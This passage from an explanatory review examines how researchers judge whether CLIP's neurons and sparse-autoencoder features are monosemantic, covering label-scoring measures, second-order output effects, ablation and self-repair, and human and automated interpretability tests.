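The same thing happens with ships and cars. Suppose the collection contains images of 60 ships, 40 cars and 300 other vehicles, and the neuron responds to all the ships and cars and nothing else. The last column of the table gives the overlap, which is the number of images that both fit the label and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do either.

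| Label | Share of the neuron's images that fit the label | Share of the label's images that activate the neuron | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship | 60% | 100% | 0.60 |
| Vehicle | 100% | 25% | 0.25 |
| Ship or car | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |

The first column of percentages is based only on the exemplars and is higher for "vehicle" than for "ship". The second is based only on how the label's images affect the neuron and doesn't distinguish "ship" from "ship or car". The overlap takes both into account and is highest for the correct label.

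Oikarinen and colleagues turned this idea into two tests of the measures that researchers use to score labels. Both start with a label that describes a neuron well. In the first test, they randomly marked half of the images that fit the label as not fitting, to imitate a label that is too narrow. In the second, they randomly marked extra images as fitting, doubling the total, to imitate one that is too broad. A good measure should give a lower score in both cases. Only five of the 18 measures reliably did, including the overlap and ordinary correlation. Judging a label by the neuron's strongest images never detected the extra images. The evaluators used this method to get the 65.5% for CLIP-Dissect, so some of the labels they approved may have been too broad. CLIP-Dissect's own scoring measure passed with some settings and failed with others.

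A label that names only one of a neuron's concepts is too narrow by this standard, but tests with generated images have trouble detecting this. *CoSy* (2024) generates images of the label and checks whether they activate the neuron more than ordinary photographs do. Images of ships would strongly activate the ship-and-car neuron, so "ship" would pass. "Car" would also pass if someone tested it, but the result for "ship" would not suggest that cars are missing.

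*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for further meanings. It gives a language model a list of concepts with the neuron's average response to each, and the model proposes a new concept. An image generator makes five pictures of that concept, and *LINE* adds the neuron's response to the list. After ten rounds, the language model also proposes a more general concept that covers the top three. For one neuron, the search went from "pool table" to "weightlifting", which activated it more strongly, and then to "physical exercise". On ViT-B/16, a picture of the concept in *LINE*'s label activated the neuron more than a control image did 94% of the time, compared with 74% for CLIP-Dissect. The size of this improvement is hard to interpret, because the measure can fail to detect that a label is too narrow, and *LINE* searches directly for concepts that activate the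 neuron strongly.

For CLIP, *LINE* has the advantage of scoring concepts by the neuron's own response, so a confusion in CLIP can't make a bad label look good in the same way. If both "actor" and "velociraptor" activate a neuron, both will be high on the list. The final label could still hide the mixture, since the last step asks for a general concept that covers several others, but anyone can read the whole list. Zaigrajew and colleagues tested *LINE* on ResNets and two vision transformers, none of them CLIP encoders. Their image generation prompts ask for "a realistic photo", which would leave out drawings and written names. Studying the Spider-Man neuron this way would require asking for those too and recording the response to each form separately.

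## What do a neuron's effects on CLIP's output show about its meaning?

The images that activate a neuron show what it detects, but not what CLIP does with the information. Studies of CLIP's output suggest that most concepts draw on several neurons and that one neuron often contributes to several concepts. This rules out a scheme with one neuron per concept, but it doesn't establish how many neurons mix *unrelated* concepts. Goh and colleagues counted the polysemantic neurons in their sample of 50, but they judged neurons by what activates them. None of these studies counts polysemantic neurons by their effects on the output.

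### Three neurons per class

In 2021, Goh and colleagues used a linear probe to classify ImageNet photographs from the activations of neurons, here the ResNet channels in CLIP's last convolutional layer. The probe has a weight for each neuron and class, and they kept nearly all the weights at zero, so that each class used only three neurons on average. The right class was among the probe's five best guesses for 56.4% of photographs, compared with 0.5% for random guessing.

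A full classifier over 2,560 channels and 1,000 classes would have 2.56 million weights, and this one used roughly 0.1% of them. If CLIP spread every concept evenly over the layer, three neurons would contain very little information about a class. The result is therefore good evidence that single channels carry useful information.

However, most of these neurons don't correspond to one class. Bird neurons support classes such as bald eagles, magpies, albatrosses and jays, and other neurons support whole groups such as dogs or string instruments. To recognize a magpie, the classifier has to combine a bird neuron with something else.

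Polysemantic neurons can work in such a classifier too. One channel responds to waste containers and to necklaces, and ImageNet has a class for each. The classifier could use the channel for both classes and rely on a second neuron, perhaps one for jewellery, to tell them apart. When Goh and colleagues added the word "trash" to 1,000 photographs, a linear classifier built on CLIP chose "waste container" for 95.4% of them. The written word therefore had the same effect on the result as the object, as one would hope for a multimodal neuron, and the link with necklaces didn't prevent this. When they added dollar signs instead, the classifier chose "piggy bank" for only 36.4% of photographs, even though CLIP has a finance neuron that fires for both piggy banks and the string "$$$".

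### Emotions built from several neurons

A classifier trained on ImageNet labels shows what information the neurons contain, but CLIP might not use it in the same way. To study CLIP's own matching of images with text, Goh and colleagues simplified its attention-pooling layer by ignoring differences between locations in the picture. The match between an image and a text is then approximately

xᵀWt / (|x||t|)

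where x is the list of channel activations, t is the text's vector and W is a fixed matrix. For any sentence, the product Wt gives a weight for each neuron, which shows how much that neuron helps or hurts the match.

They calculated these weights for sentences such as "I feel jealous", using a long list of emotion words, and then searched for the few neurons that best distinguished each emotion from the others. They also removed some neurons by hand, such as those that respond to bigrams (pairs of adjacent letters or words). Among the results were:

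- jealous = success + grumpy
- bored = relaxed + grumpy
- surprised = celebration + shock
- intimate = soft smile + heart − sick

So CLIP can represent jealousy without a jealousy neuron. The grumpy neuron contributes to at least two emotions, "jealous" and "bored", which are related to grumpiness but distinct from it. It might do so while responding only to grumpy faces and words. Other contributions are less closely related to what the neuron detects. A neuron for the years 2000 to 2012 contributes to "embarrassed", and one for lightning contributes to "powerful". Some contributions reflect prejudice, as when a neuron for overweight people contributes to "confident" and one for Asian culture to "pressured".

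Read most strictly, the third standard requires a neuron's output to push towards texts about one concept, and all of these neurons fail it. That seems too strict, since a neuron that reliably detects lightning is useful for many captions. It is more informative to ask whether the texts a neuron pushes towards have anything else in common.

The weights depend on a rough approximation, so Goh and colleagues tested them. For each emotion they displayed, they took the most important neuron, raised its activation in the last layer while CLIP processed a blank image, and confirmed that the image then matched the emotion word better. This test verifies only the first term of each sum.

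### Following an MLP unit to the output

Gandelsman and colleagues traced the effects of MLP units in vision transformers, mainly in the CLIP model ViT-B/32. This is harder than tracing a channel in a ResNet's last layer, because several more layers usually lie between an MLP unit and the output. The transformer processes the patches of the image along with an extra vector called the class token. Attention heads copy information from the patches into the class token, and CLIP computes its output from that token alone.

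The second-order effect is what a neuron contributes to the output through these heads. One can derive it in four steps:

1. On patch i, the neuron has activation pᵢ and adds pᵢw to the residual stream, where w is a fixed vector.
2. A later head h gives patch i an attention weight aᵢ and multiplies the patch's vector by a fixed matrix V. The neuron's share of what the head copies into the class token is the sum of pᵢaᵢVw over all patches.
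3. CLIP multiplies the class token by another fixed matrix, P, to get the output vector. The neuron's contribution through this head is therefore (Σᵢ pᵢaᵢ) × PVw.
4. Adding the contributions through every head in every later layer gives the second-order effect:

φ = Σₕ (Σᵢ pᵢaᵢʰ) × PVₕw

The part in brackets is a single number that depends on the picture, while PVₕw is a direction that stays the same for every picture. Suppose the neuron fires on only one patch, with an activation of 2, and head A gives that patch a weight of 0.5 while head B gives it 0.1. The second-order effect is then 1.0 times A's direction plus 0.2 times B's. These directions lie in the same space as CLIP's text vectors, so one can compare them with words.

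The formula leaves out normalization layers, which the full calculation includes. It also treats the attention weights and later MLP units as fixed. Gandelsman and colleagues acknowledge that a neuron could also affect the output by changing where later heads attend or by activating other neurons, and their method misses both effects.

### Why simpler measurements can mislead

A neuron's direct effect on the output is what it adds to the class token itself, multiplied by P. In CLIP's transformers, the direct effects of the MLP layers are almost the same for every image, so they can't help distinguish one image from another.

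Researchers can also ablate a neuron, which means replacing its activation with its average and seeing how the output changes. This test can miss a neuron's role when other neurons have the same effect. Suppose ten neurons each add 1 to CLIP's score for "ship", and "truck" has a score of 7. Removing any one of the ten lowers the score for "ship" from 10 to 9, so "ship" still scores highest and each neuron appears useless.

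Gandelsman and colleagues believe that many of CLIP's neurons encode the same concept, but they don't measure how many. One of their results is weak evidence against this redundancy. For a few images, they collected the neurons with unusually large effects, between 29 and 59 per image, and combined the words that described those neurons. The top word for each image came from only one or two of them. The evidence is weak because the other neurons' descriptions might use different words for the same thing, such as "boat" instead of "yacht".

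Ablation can also mislead if later parts of the network compensate for the loss, which researchers call self-repair. Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the activation of every neuron in layer 9 with its average and let the rest of the network respond, and accuracy on ImageNet fell to 52.3%. When they replaced only the neurons' second-order effects and kept everything else as it was, accuracy fell to 29.6%. The first change removes more of what the neurons do but causes less harm. Redundancy with neurons in other layers can't explain the difference, because those neurons are present in both cases. The later layers must have offset part of the damage when they could respond.

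*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026), a study of language models, suggests a different interpretation of such results. It argues that apparent self-repair comes from counterweights, components that oppose a neuron's signal all the time. Suppose neuron A adds 1 to the score for "ship" and a later neuron B subtracts 0.6 in response, for a net gain of 0.4. Removing A also ends B's subtraction, so the score falls by 0.4 rather than 1, and B appears to have repaired the damage when it has only stopped opposing A.

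To test this, Ahmad and colleagues changed the signal in important neurons by degrees while four language models judged whether statements were true. A repair mechanism should do nothing until the signal is weak enough and then switch on, whereas a counterweight should respond in proportion. Of 81 later components, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of those were counterweights. Straight lines fitted at three signal strengths also predicted the responses at two strengths in between fairly well. (Since the researchers chose components whose outputs were linked to words for truth or falsity, the proportion may be different elsewhere.)

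If CLIP works the same way, the figure of 29.6% exaggerates how much the neurons matter. Deleting A's contribution while leaving B's in place changes the score from 0.4 to −0.6, which the network would never produce by itself. The second-order effect would then describe what a neuron sends towards the output, while ablation would describe what remains after other components have opposed it. The second-order effect is probably more useful for working out what a single neuron means. But a neuron that pushes the output towards two concepts may do less harm than its second-order effect suggests, because other components could cancel one of them.

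### Strong effects on few images

The neurons with the largest second-order effects are in layers 8 to 10 of ViT-B/32. Each has a significant effect on less than 2% of images. Gandelsman and colleagues showed this by replacing the effects with their averages for some of the images. Accuracy fell considerably when they did this for the 100 images where a neuron's effect was largest, but changed little when they did it for the other images.

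This suggests that a neuron's weak activations have little influence on CLIP's answers. Oikarinen and Weng found nearly the opposite in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, where most of a channel's effect came from its weaker activations. The studies used different networks and methods, and accuracy can miss small changes. But if the result for CLIP holds, a second concept that only weakly activates a neuron matters less to the output than to whether the neuron counts as monosemantic.

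A neuron that affects few images can still affect more than one concept. In a sample of 5,000 ImageNet images, 2% is 100 images. The sample would contain about five images of each class, so those 100 could include every image from 20 classes.

Gandelsman and colleagues also found that a single direction describes each neuron's effect quite well. The formula doesn't guarantee this, because each later attention head has its own direction, so a neuron followed by two attention layers of 12 heads each has 24 directions. They chose the single direction with principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. This direction explained 48.2% of the variance in the second-order effects of layer 9, compared with 11.0% for the effects measured by ablation. Describing every neuron in a layer by only its own single direction barely reduced accuracy, so most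 of the remaining variance seems not to affect which class CLIP chooses.

A neuron that pushes CLIP's output in a single direction can still have more than one meaning, because that direction can lie halfway between two concepts. If the vectors for "yacht" and "cabriolet" were at right angles, a direction halfway between them would have a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each. A neuron with that direction would push the output towards both words every time it fired, even if the picture showed only a yacht.

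### Describing a direction with words

Gandelsman and colleagues wrote a direction as a weighted sum of text vectors to find out which concepts it contains. Their program first picks the text whose vector best fits the direction, then repeatedly adds the text that best fits the remainder, readjusting all the weights each time. As candidate texts, they tried lists of common English words and about 28,000 image descriptions written by a chatbot. This method describes what the neuron does to the output, whereas CLIP-Dissect gives each neuron one word based on the images that activate it most strongly.

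Here are the top results for four neurons in layer 9. A minus sign means that the text has a negative weight.

| Neuron | Common words | Image descriptions (shortened) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | snowy, frost, closings, advent | falling snowflakes; extreme weather; − bucket on a construction site; holiday service |
| 2137 | refreshments, gelatin, sour, cosmopolitan | lime garnish; candies in glass containers; − lifeboat equipment; melting popsicle |
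| 2914 | motorhome, yacht, cirrus, cabriolet | stretch limousine; pinstriped suit; celebrity endorsing a brand; Bullmastiff's neck folds |
| 974 | runners, races, − dolphin, expiration | − a race; − running dog; − fishing competition; hammerhead shark |

Neuron 2914 links yachts with cabriolets, and the pictures on which it has the largest effect include both cars and boats. But these concepts may be related. Yachts, cabriolets, motorhomes and limousines are all vehicles, mostly expensive ones, and a pinstriped suit also fits a theme of wealth, though the Bullmastiff does not. One could test this theme by measuring the neuron's effect on pictures of rowing boats and cheap cars. A large effect would rule out wealth as the explanation.

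Other neurons in the table look more monosemantic. Neuron 4 seems to be about winter, if "closings" refers to schools closing for snow, and neuron 2137 seems to be about sweets and drinks. Gandelsman and colleagues write in their abstract that each neuron corresponds to multiple, often unrelated concepts, but when they discuss their examples, they claim this only for some neurons. They don't report what fraction of neurons are polysemantic, and they print lists for only eight of the roughly 3,000 neurons in the layer.

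The table also doesn't show whether neuron 974 pushes the output towards races or away from them. Races have a positive weight in one column and a negative weight in the other, and sea animals have the opposite signs. Reversing every sign in one column would make the two columns agree. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so the mismatch may have arisen because the researchers computed the component separately for the two lists.

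It took about 128 texts per neuron to get close to CLIP's original accuracy, but this doesn't mean that each neuron has 128 meanings. Text vectors overlap, so "yacht", "boat" and "sailing" may describe the same part of a direction. A concept with no exact name, such as a harbour on a sunny day, would need several words even if it were the neuron's only concept. A long list is also to be expected because the output vector of ViT-B/32 has 512 entries, and any direction in that space, even a meaningless one, can be written as a mixture of 512 independent texts. Finally, the experiment replaced every neuron in the layer at once, so small errors in thousands of directions could add up.

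The first few texts are more informative, but they are useful only for deciding what to check. A better test of polysemanticity would group the texts by meaning and measure how much of the direction each group explains. It would also repeat the analysis on random directions to show how many groups appear by chance.

### Testing the word lists on new images

If neurons link unrelated concepts, those links should cause mistakes. Gandelsman and colleagues used their word lists to predict which unrelated things would make CLIP confuse one class with another. They generated pictures of the true object with those things and had CLIP classify each picture as one of the two classes. They removed pictures that contained the other class's object or lacked the true one.

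They compared the results with three baselines. One used randomly chosen neurons, another used word lists based on ablation, and the third ignored neurons and used the words whose text vectors best matched the difference between the two classes. The table shows how many pictures out of 100 CLIP got wrong, averaged over three repetitions.

| True object and wrong answer | Random neurons | Ablation | Similar words | Second-order effects |
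|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse, automobile | 1.0 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 5.3 |
| Dog, deer | 0.3 | 6.3 | 3.3 | 22.7 |
| Bird, frog | 0.3 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 8.0 |
| Ship, truck | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| Ship, automobile | 1.3 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 7.0 |

The second-order word lists produced the most mistakes in every row, averaging 9.7 compared with about 2 for the better baselines. The advantage is uncertain for horses and birds, where the results varied a lot between repetitions, but clear for dogs. If the mistakes came only from words that CLIP's text encoder places near the wrong class, the baseline that used similar words should have done as well. The neurons therefore contain extra information about which things CLIP confuses.

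This result supports the claim that CLIP's neurons link different concepts, but it doesn't show that any particular neuron is polysemantic. The researchers chose words by adding up their weights across 100 neurons, so a word could rank highly because of many small contributions. Some links may also be ordinary associations. A woodland neuron could contribute to "deer" and to other things found in woods, and pictures full of those things might make CLIP answer "deer" even though the neuron has a single theme. On average, fewer than 10% of the pictures made CLIP give the wrong answer, so any mixing of concepts usually doesn't change its answer.

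### ResNet channels act through many heads

Bu and Gandelsman similarly analyzed RN50x16, a model from the ResNet family in which Goh and colleagues discovered multimodal neurons. This method works only for the last convolutional layer, because the ReLU after each addition in earlier layers makes the contributions impossible to separate. Only the attention-pooling layer follows the last convolutional layer, so the contributions of all channels through all 48 heads add up to CLIP's whole output.

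They replaced the contributions with simplified versions and measured accuracy on ImageNet. They did this for RN50x16 and for a larger model, RN50x64.

| What they kept | RN50x16 | RN50x64 |
|---|---|---|
| Full contributions | 70.7% | 73.9% |
| One direction per neuron | 66.9% | 71.0% |
| Two directions per neuron | 69.0% | 72.8% |
| Three directions per neuron | 69.7% | 73.3% |
| Four directions per neuron | 70.0% | not reported |
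| One direction per neuron–head pair | 70.7% | 73.9% |

The last row follows from the architecture, though Bu and Gandelsman present it as a finding. As in the formula for transformers, a neuron's contribution through one head is always a number multiplied by a fixed direction, so keeping that direction loses nothing. The results for whole neurons are more informative, because a channel can push CLIP's output in somewhat different directions in different pictures, depending on which heads attend to the places where it fires.

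This result makes ResNet channels look less simple than the transformer's MLP units, for which one direction was almost enough, but the ResNet test was also harder. In the transformer, the researchers simplified one layer at a time, and the rest of the network still contributed to the output as usual. In the ResNet, the simplified contributions made up the entire output, so any error had more effect. Given that, a loss of 3.8 percentage points is fairly small.

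A neuron can have several directions and still be monosemantic. Neuron 624 responds to butterflies, and its top words are "wings", "butterfly" and "kite". Its effect through head 21 is largest on pictures of clothing with butterflies on it. The neuron and the head together are therefore more specific than the neuron alone, but both concern butterflies.

Bu and Gandelsman looked for further sub-concepts in six neurons and found several in each. They had drawn the six at random from a pool of 30 neurons whose directions closely matched an English word, so the six were probably cleaner than average. With 48 heads to search, the top pictures for some heads would also be likely to share a detail by chance.

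One of the top ten pictures for the pair of neuron 624 and head 21 doesn't fit its butterfly theme, and the researchers found similar exceptions for other pairs. They also found that a fixed 20% of the pairs was enough to keep accuracy within about 5% of the original. Many pairs therefore have little influence on the output, whatever they respond to.

This study also shows how unreliable word lists can be. The description of neuron 624 through head 21 begins with "butterfly", "roses" (with a negative weight) and "grizzlies", and contains no word for clothing. Neuron 2384 has its largest effects on pictures of routers, but the top words for the whole neuron are "kobe", "alfa" (with a negative weight) and "redmond". Someone who saw only those words would call the neuron polysemantic or meaningless, yet its top word through head 35 is "routers". The list for the whole neuron may have failed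 because it describes a single direction, which isn't enough for many ResNet channels.

### Pushing residual-stream coordinates

Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) tested residual-stream coordinates more directly in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*. They set one unit at a time to a fixed value on every patch and measured how CLIP's probabilities for 5,000 words changed. They then squared the changes and added them up to get a steerability score. A unit scores about 1 if it moves all the probability to one word, and about 1/n if it divides the probability equally among n words.

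In layer 11 of ViT-B/32, a quarter of the coordinates (192 of 768) gave access to only about 50 of the 5,000 words. Raising one coordinate at a time therefore reaches very few of the concepts CLIP can recognize, so the others must depend on combinations of coordinates. A quarter of the dictionary features gave access to about 550 words, but there were 64 times as many features as coordinates, so the lower total for coordinates doesn't show that each one is less specific. The test used values far higher than normal, which may produce effects that never occur with real pictures.

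The score has the same weakness as counting directions or words. A unit that pushes equally towards "carrot" and "organization" gets 0.5, as does one that pushes equally towards "boat" and "ship". Joseph and colleagues recognize this problem and suggest also measuring how far each word's vector lies from the average of the whole vocabulary. But two unrelated words can lie just as far from that average as two related ones. A better measure would be the length of the average of the vectors for the words a unit promotes, because vectors for unrelated words point in different directions and give a shorter average.

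## Can people predict what CLIP's units respond to better than those of other networks?

On average, people probably can't predict what CLIP's units respond to any better than they can for other networks. When Zimmermann and colleagues tested people on units from nine networks in 2023, people did about as well on the two CLIP encoders as on the rest. In an automated version of the test, one CLIP encoder ranked near the top of the nine and the other at or near the bottom. Such tests have an advantage over word lists and expert opinion because people who misunderstand a unit will give wrong answers. But they measure only predictability, and a unit that mixes two concepts can be very predictable.

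### The forced-choice task

Zimmermann and colleagues adapted a task that Judy Borowski and others had designed for a single network. It works like this:

1. The researchers run ImageNet's training photographs through a network and rank them by how strongly they activate one unit.
2. A participant sees nine photographs from the top of the ranking on one side of the screen and nine from the bottom on the other.
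3. Two new photographs, the queries, appear in the middle. One comes from near the top of the ranking and the other from near the bottom.
4. The participant picks the query that fits the strongly activating group and rates their confidence from 1 to 3.

Thirty people recruited online judged each unit, after at least five practice trials. They were not told what the unit detects or asked to name it. A unit's score is the share of correct answers, and random guessing gives 50%. A second version of the task replaced the 18 reference photographs with feature visualizations but kept photographs as the queries.

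The standard task is deliberately easy. For each unit, the researchers built 20 trials from the 200 photographs that activated it most and the 200 that activated it least, out of about 1.28 million. Each group is only 0.016% of the collection, so the task covers an even smaller part of a unit's range than most studies of exemplars do.

### CLIP among nine networks

The study included two CLIP encoders, a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B/32. Zimmermann and colleagues say these were trained on 400 million samples from LAION, a public collection, so they may be later copies of CLIP and not OpenAI's own models. The other seven networks were image classifiers, including Inception v1, an ordinary ResNet-50 and an ordinary ViT-B/32. The researchers drew 84 units from each network.

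With photographs as references, people predicted correctly about 80% of the time for every network, and most of the differences between networks were not statistically significant. None of the newer networks beat Inception v1, which was almost ten years old. Zimmermann and colleagues concluded that larger models, more data, different architectures and different training schemes had not made units more interpretable.

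The study could have missed a small advantage for CLIP. The researchers chose enough units to detect a difference of 10 percentage points, the smallest they considered practically relevant. If the standard deviation of scores across units is 15 points, as in their pilot study, the margin of error for the difference between two networks is about 4.5 points.

Photographs helped people more than feature visualizations did in all seven networks where researchers tested both. The researchers left the two vision transformers out of this comparison because they distrusted the available visualization method, which adds so much noise that it partly searches at random. People who felt confident after seeing photographs were usually right more often. After seeing visualizations, this was true for at most two networks, so people generally couldn't tell whether a visualization had helped them.

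These results may not contradict the impression that CLIP's neurons are unusually clean, because the two concern different units. Goh and colleagues looked mainly at the last convolutional layer, where they found the multimodal neurons. Zimmermann and colleagues drew units from nearly the whole depth of each network, so any single layer of the CLIP ResNet contributed very few. In both CLIP encoders, later layers scored clearly higher than early ones, while most of the other networks showed no substantial trend. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that training on large datasets may make later layers more interpretable and early ones less so. CLIP's last layer could therefore be cleaner than those of other networks even though CLIP's average across layers is ordinary, but the study sampled too few units per layer to check.

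The multimodal neurons were remarkable because they respond to drawings and written names of a subject as well as photos of it. The task also doesn't test this, because participants see only ImageNet pictures, which rarely include drawings or written names.

Zimmermann and colleagues also ran harder versions of the task on the CLIP ResNet-50 and the ordinary one, taking the queries from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of activation. Accuracy dropped sharply at the 99th percentile for both networks, and with visualizations it fell almost to chance. Units that people understood well in the easy task often did poorly in the harder ones. The researchers considered the test fair because a unit's activations form one smooth distribution with no separate peak at the top, so they expected the unit to behave similarly throughout. But a smooth distribution can still contain two concepts. The invented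 neuron that responds strongly to Spider-Man and weakly to tulips has no separate peak either, because its many weak activations give way to fewer strong ones. People may do worse in the harder task because the images show the concept less clearly, or because they show a different one.

### Replacing people with a similarity measure

Testing all of Inception v1's roughly 7,000 units with human participants would cost about $25,000. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) replaced the participants with DreamSim, a program that estimates how similar two images look to people.

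Let E⁺ be the nine strongly activating references, E⁻ the nine weakly activating ones, and s(q, E) the average similarity between a query q and the images in a group. The program first calculates how much better each query fits the strong group than the weak one:

Δ(q) = s(q, E⁺) − s(q, E⁻)

It then compares the strong query q⁺ with the weak query q⁻ to estimate the probability of a correct answer:

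p = σ((Δ(q⁺) − Δ(q⁻)) / 0.16)

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability, and the unit's machine interpretability score is the average of p over 20 trials. (The paper multiplies by 0.16 instead of dividing, but then no score could reach 0.66, and it reports much higher ones.)

Suppose a neuron responds only to cats. The strong query has a similarity of 0.7 to the strong references and 0.2 to the weak ones, while the weak query has similarities of 0.2 and 0.3, respectively. Δ is then 0.5 for the strong query and −0.1 for the weak one. Dividing the difference of 0.6 by 0.16 gives 3.75, which yields a probability of 0.98.

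The machine scores correlated with human scores at 0.80 across individual units. Since each human score comes from only about 30 answers, random error would limit even a perfect measure to about 0.82. The researchers also used the machine scores to pick the untested units predicted to be the 42 easiest and 42 hardest in each of two classifiers, and new participants did much better on the easy ones. An earlier, simpler similarity measure, from *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023), matched human results only in the early layers of a ResNet-50.

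They then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks. The network averages ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and Inception v1 had the highest. Among the nine networks from the human study, the CLIP ResNet-50 ranked near the top and the CLIP ViT-B/32 at or near the bottom. The ordinary versions of these two designs ranked fairly close to their CLIP counterparts, so a network's design seems to matter more here than CLIP's training.

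However, the transformer's low ranking may be weak evidence about its hidden MLP units. At least one of the CLIP transformer units in the human study was a component of the output an MLP adds to the residual stream, where mixed responses are normal, rather than a hidden unit.

The networks' best units were about equally predictable, with the top 5% scoring roughly 0.95 or more. The averages differed mainly because some networks had more low-scoring units. In the networks with the widest spread, a separate group of units scored just above 0.5, which means the references gave almost no help. A few striking neurons are therefore poor evidence that CLIP is special, since almost any of these networks probably has some very predictable units.

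Superposition might explain why some units are hard to predict. If networks mix concepts because they have too few neurons to represent each one separately, units in wider layers should be easier to predict. Zimmermann and colleagues found a correlation of 0.94 between width and score after averaging the layers into five groups, but only 0.26 across individual layers, so width explains little about any particular layer's score. Wider layers also tend to come later in many networks, and later layers scored higher, so depth may account for some of the correlation.

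### Answering by elimination

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, object that participants can choose correctly without understanding what activates a unit. For example, if the weakly activating references all show corn and one query shows corn, the other query must be the correct choice, whatever it shows.

To measure this effect, they replaced the strongly activating references with images from the middle of the ranking, which carry almost no information about the unit. People should then have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for the ordinary ResNet-50 and 53.6% for the ordinary ViT-B/32.

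In the 2023 study, the ResNet had scored 83% and the transformer 80%. Colin and colleagues subtract the new baselines and conclude that the ranking reverses, because the transformer is 26 points above its baseline and the ResNet only 23. But the transformer's lower baseline also left it more room to improve. The ResNet gained 23 of a possible 40 points and the transformer 26.4 of a possible 46.4, which is about 57% in both cases. The control shows that the raw scores are inflated by different amounts, but not that the transformer's units are more interpretable. It also didn't include a CLIP encoder, so nobody knows how much elimination contributed to CLIP's 80%.

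Their second objection is that neurons are often polysemantic. Their earlier study of convolutional networks, *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (2024), found that testing neurons can hide differences between networks, because superposition affects some networks more than others. They tested people on dictionary features instead, so their results don't show how monosemantic CLIP's neurons are.

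### Pointing at a feature and describing it

Colin and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the final output of each of six vision transformers, including CLIP ViT-B/16 and SigLIP. For each of 559 ImageNet photographs, they chose the three features that mattered most to an ImageNet classifier built on the network. Participants saw a visualization of a feature, nine photographs that strongly activated it, and heatmaps of where it fired. The task had no weakly activating images, which removed the shortcut. The analysis included about 13,400 answers from 377 people.

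In the first test, people clicked where they expected the feature to fire in a new photograph. A click where it fired most strongly scored 100, and a click where it fired at average strength scored 50. In the second test, people wrote a short description of the feature. The researchers measured how well each description matched the feature's strongest image patches, and how similar the descriptions of the same feature were across people.

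| Network | Training | Pointing | Match with images | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16 (smaller) | labels | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 |
| ViT-B/16 | labels | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 |
| CLIP | captions | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 |
| SigLIP | captions | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 |
| DINOv3 | images only | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 |
| DINOv2 | images only | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 |

CLIP scored lower than the label-trained network of the same size on all three measures. Among the four networks trained without labels, it had the best match with images and was nearly tied with DINOv3 for pointing. However, people's descriptions of its features agreed less than their descriptions of DINOv3's or SigLIP's features.

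The size of CLIP's deficit is uncertain. When the researchers rescored the clicks with a different heatmap method, CLIP got 72.2, the label-trained ViT-B/16 got 73.8, and the smaller label-trained network fell behind CLIP with 69.2. The description scores have a different problem, because the program that matched descriptions with images was itself CLIP ViT-B/16. Most alternative programs gave a similar ranking, but with BLIP, CLIP scored well below both DINO networks.

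The choice of features probably also favoured the label-trained networks. The photographs, the classifier and the labels those networks had learned all came from ImageNet. A CLIP feature for written brand names or for sadness would rarely be among the three most important for recognizing an ImageNet object.

The pointing score favors features that fire in one small area. Across the six networks, people did better at pointing when the heatmaps were more concentrated, with a correlation of 0.91. The score suits a feature that detects wheels, but a feature for a whole subject, such as mental illness or a country, might fire all over a picture and still represent one concept.

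### Predictable units that mix concepts

Suppose a neuron responds equally to cats and cars. Its nine strong references show five cats and four cars, and the two queries show a cat and a bowl of soup. People would choose the cat nearly 100% of the time because it clearly matches the references, even though the neuron is polysemantic.

The mixture would barely lower the automated score either. If a cat has a similarity of 0.7 to other cats and 0.2 to cars, its average similarity to the nine references is 0.48. With the other numbers from the earlier example unchanged, the probability of a correct answer falls from 0.98 to 0.91, which is still as high as the average for units in the best of the 835 networks.

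A unit can also be predictable without representing anything a person would call a concept. Zimmermann and colleagues tested the units of a ResNet-50 before and during training. The units scored above chance even before training, seemingly because many responded to colour. Their average score rose to about 0.93 after one pass through the training images, then declined as the network became more accurate. The researchers suspect the network first learns simple colours and shapes, which people recognize easily, and later replaces them with more complex features. If so, the decline doesn't mean the units became more polysemantic.

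Low scores are just as ambiguous. A neuron for South Africa might respond to the country's flag, its landscapes and the title of a television drama. Participants who don't know the drama can't connect its title with the flag, so they may choose wrongly even though the neuron has a single subject. And if ImageNet contains too few pictures of that subject, even the strongest references would be poor examples.

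The task could test for monosemanticity if the references came from one facet and the query from another. For the Spider-Man neuron, the references could be photographs of spiders, and participants would choose between images of the written words "spider" and "teapot". They should succeed, because the two facets share a concept. For the neuron that responds to actors and velociraptors, participants who saw only photographs of actors would have no reason to choose a dinosaur over another animal. Researchers would have to leave out the weakly activating references, so that participants couldn't answer by elimination, and use concepts that the participants know.

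## Do sparse dictionary features score as more monosemantic than the neurons?

Dictionary features score much higher than CLIP's original units, but the comparison exaggerates their advantage. On the MonoSemanticity score (MS), the best original unit scores 0.01 in every layer tested, while the best feature scores between 0.57 and 1.00. However, almost any unit that is partly active for every picture scores near 0.01, even if the pictures that activate it most all show the same thing. Features also average only 0.03 to 0.23, far below the best ones.

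The original units in this comparison are coordinates of a vision transformer's residual stream or of CLIP's output vector. Neither has a privileged basis. For the output vector, this is because rotating the image and text vectors together leaves every cosine similarity unchanged. Mixed responses are normal in such coordinates, so the results don't show that dictionary features are more monosemantic than the ResNet channels that Goh and colleagues studied, or than hidden MLP units.

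### Training a sparse autoencoder on CLIP

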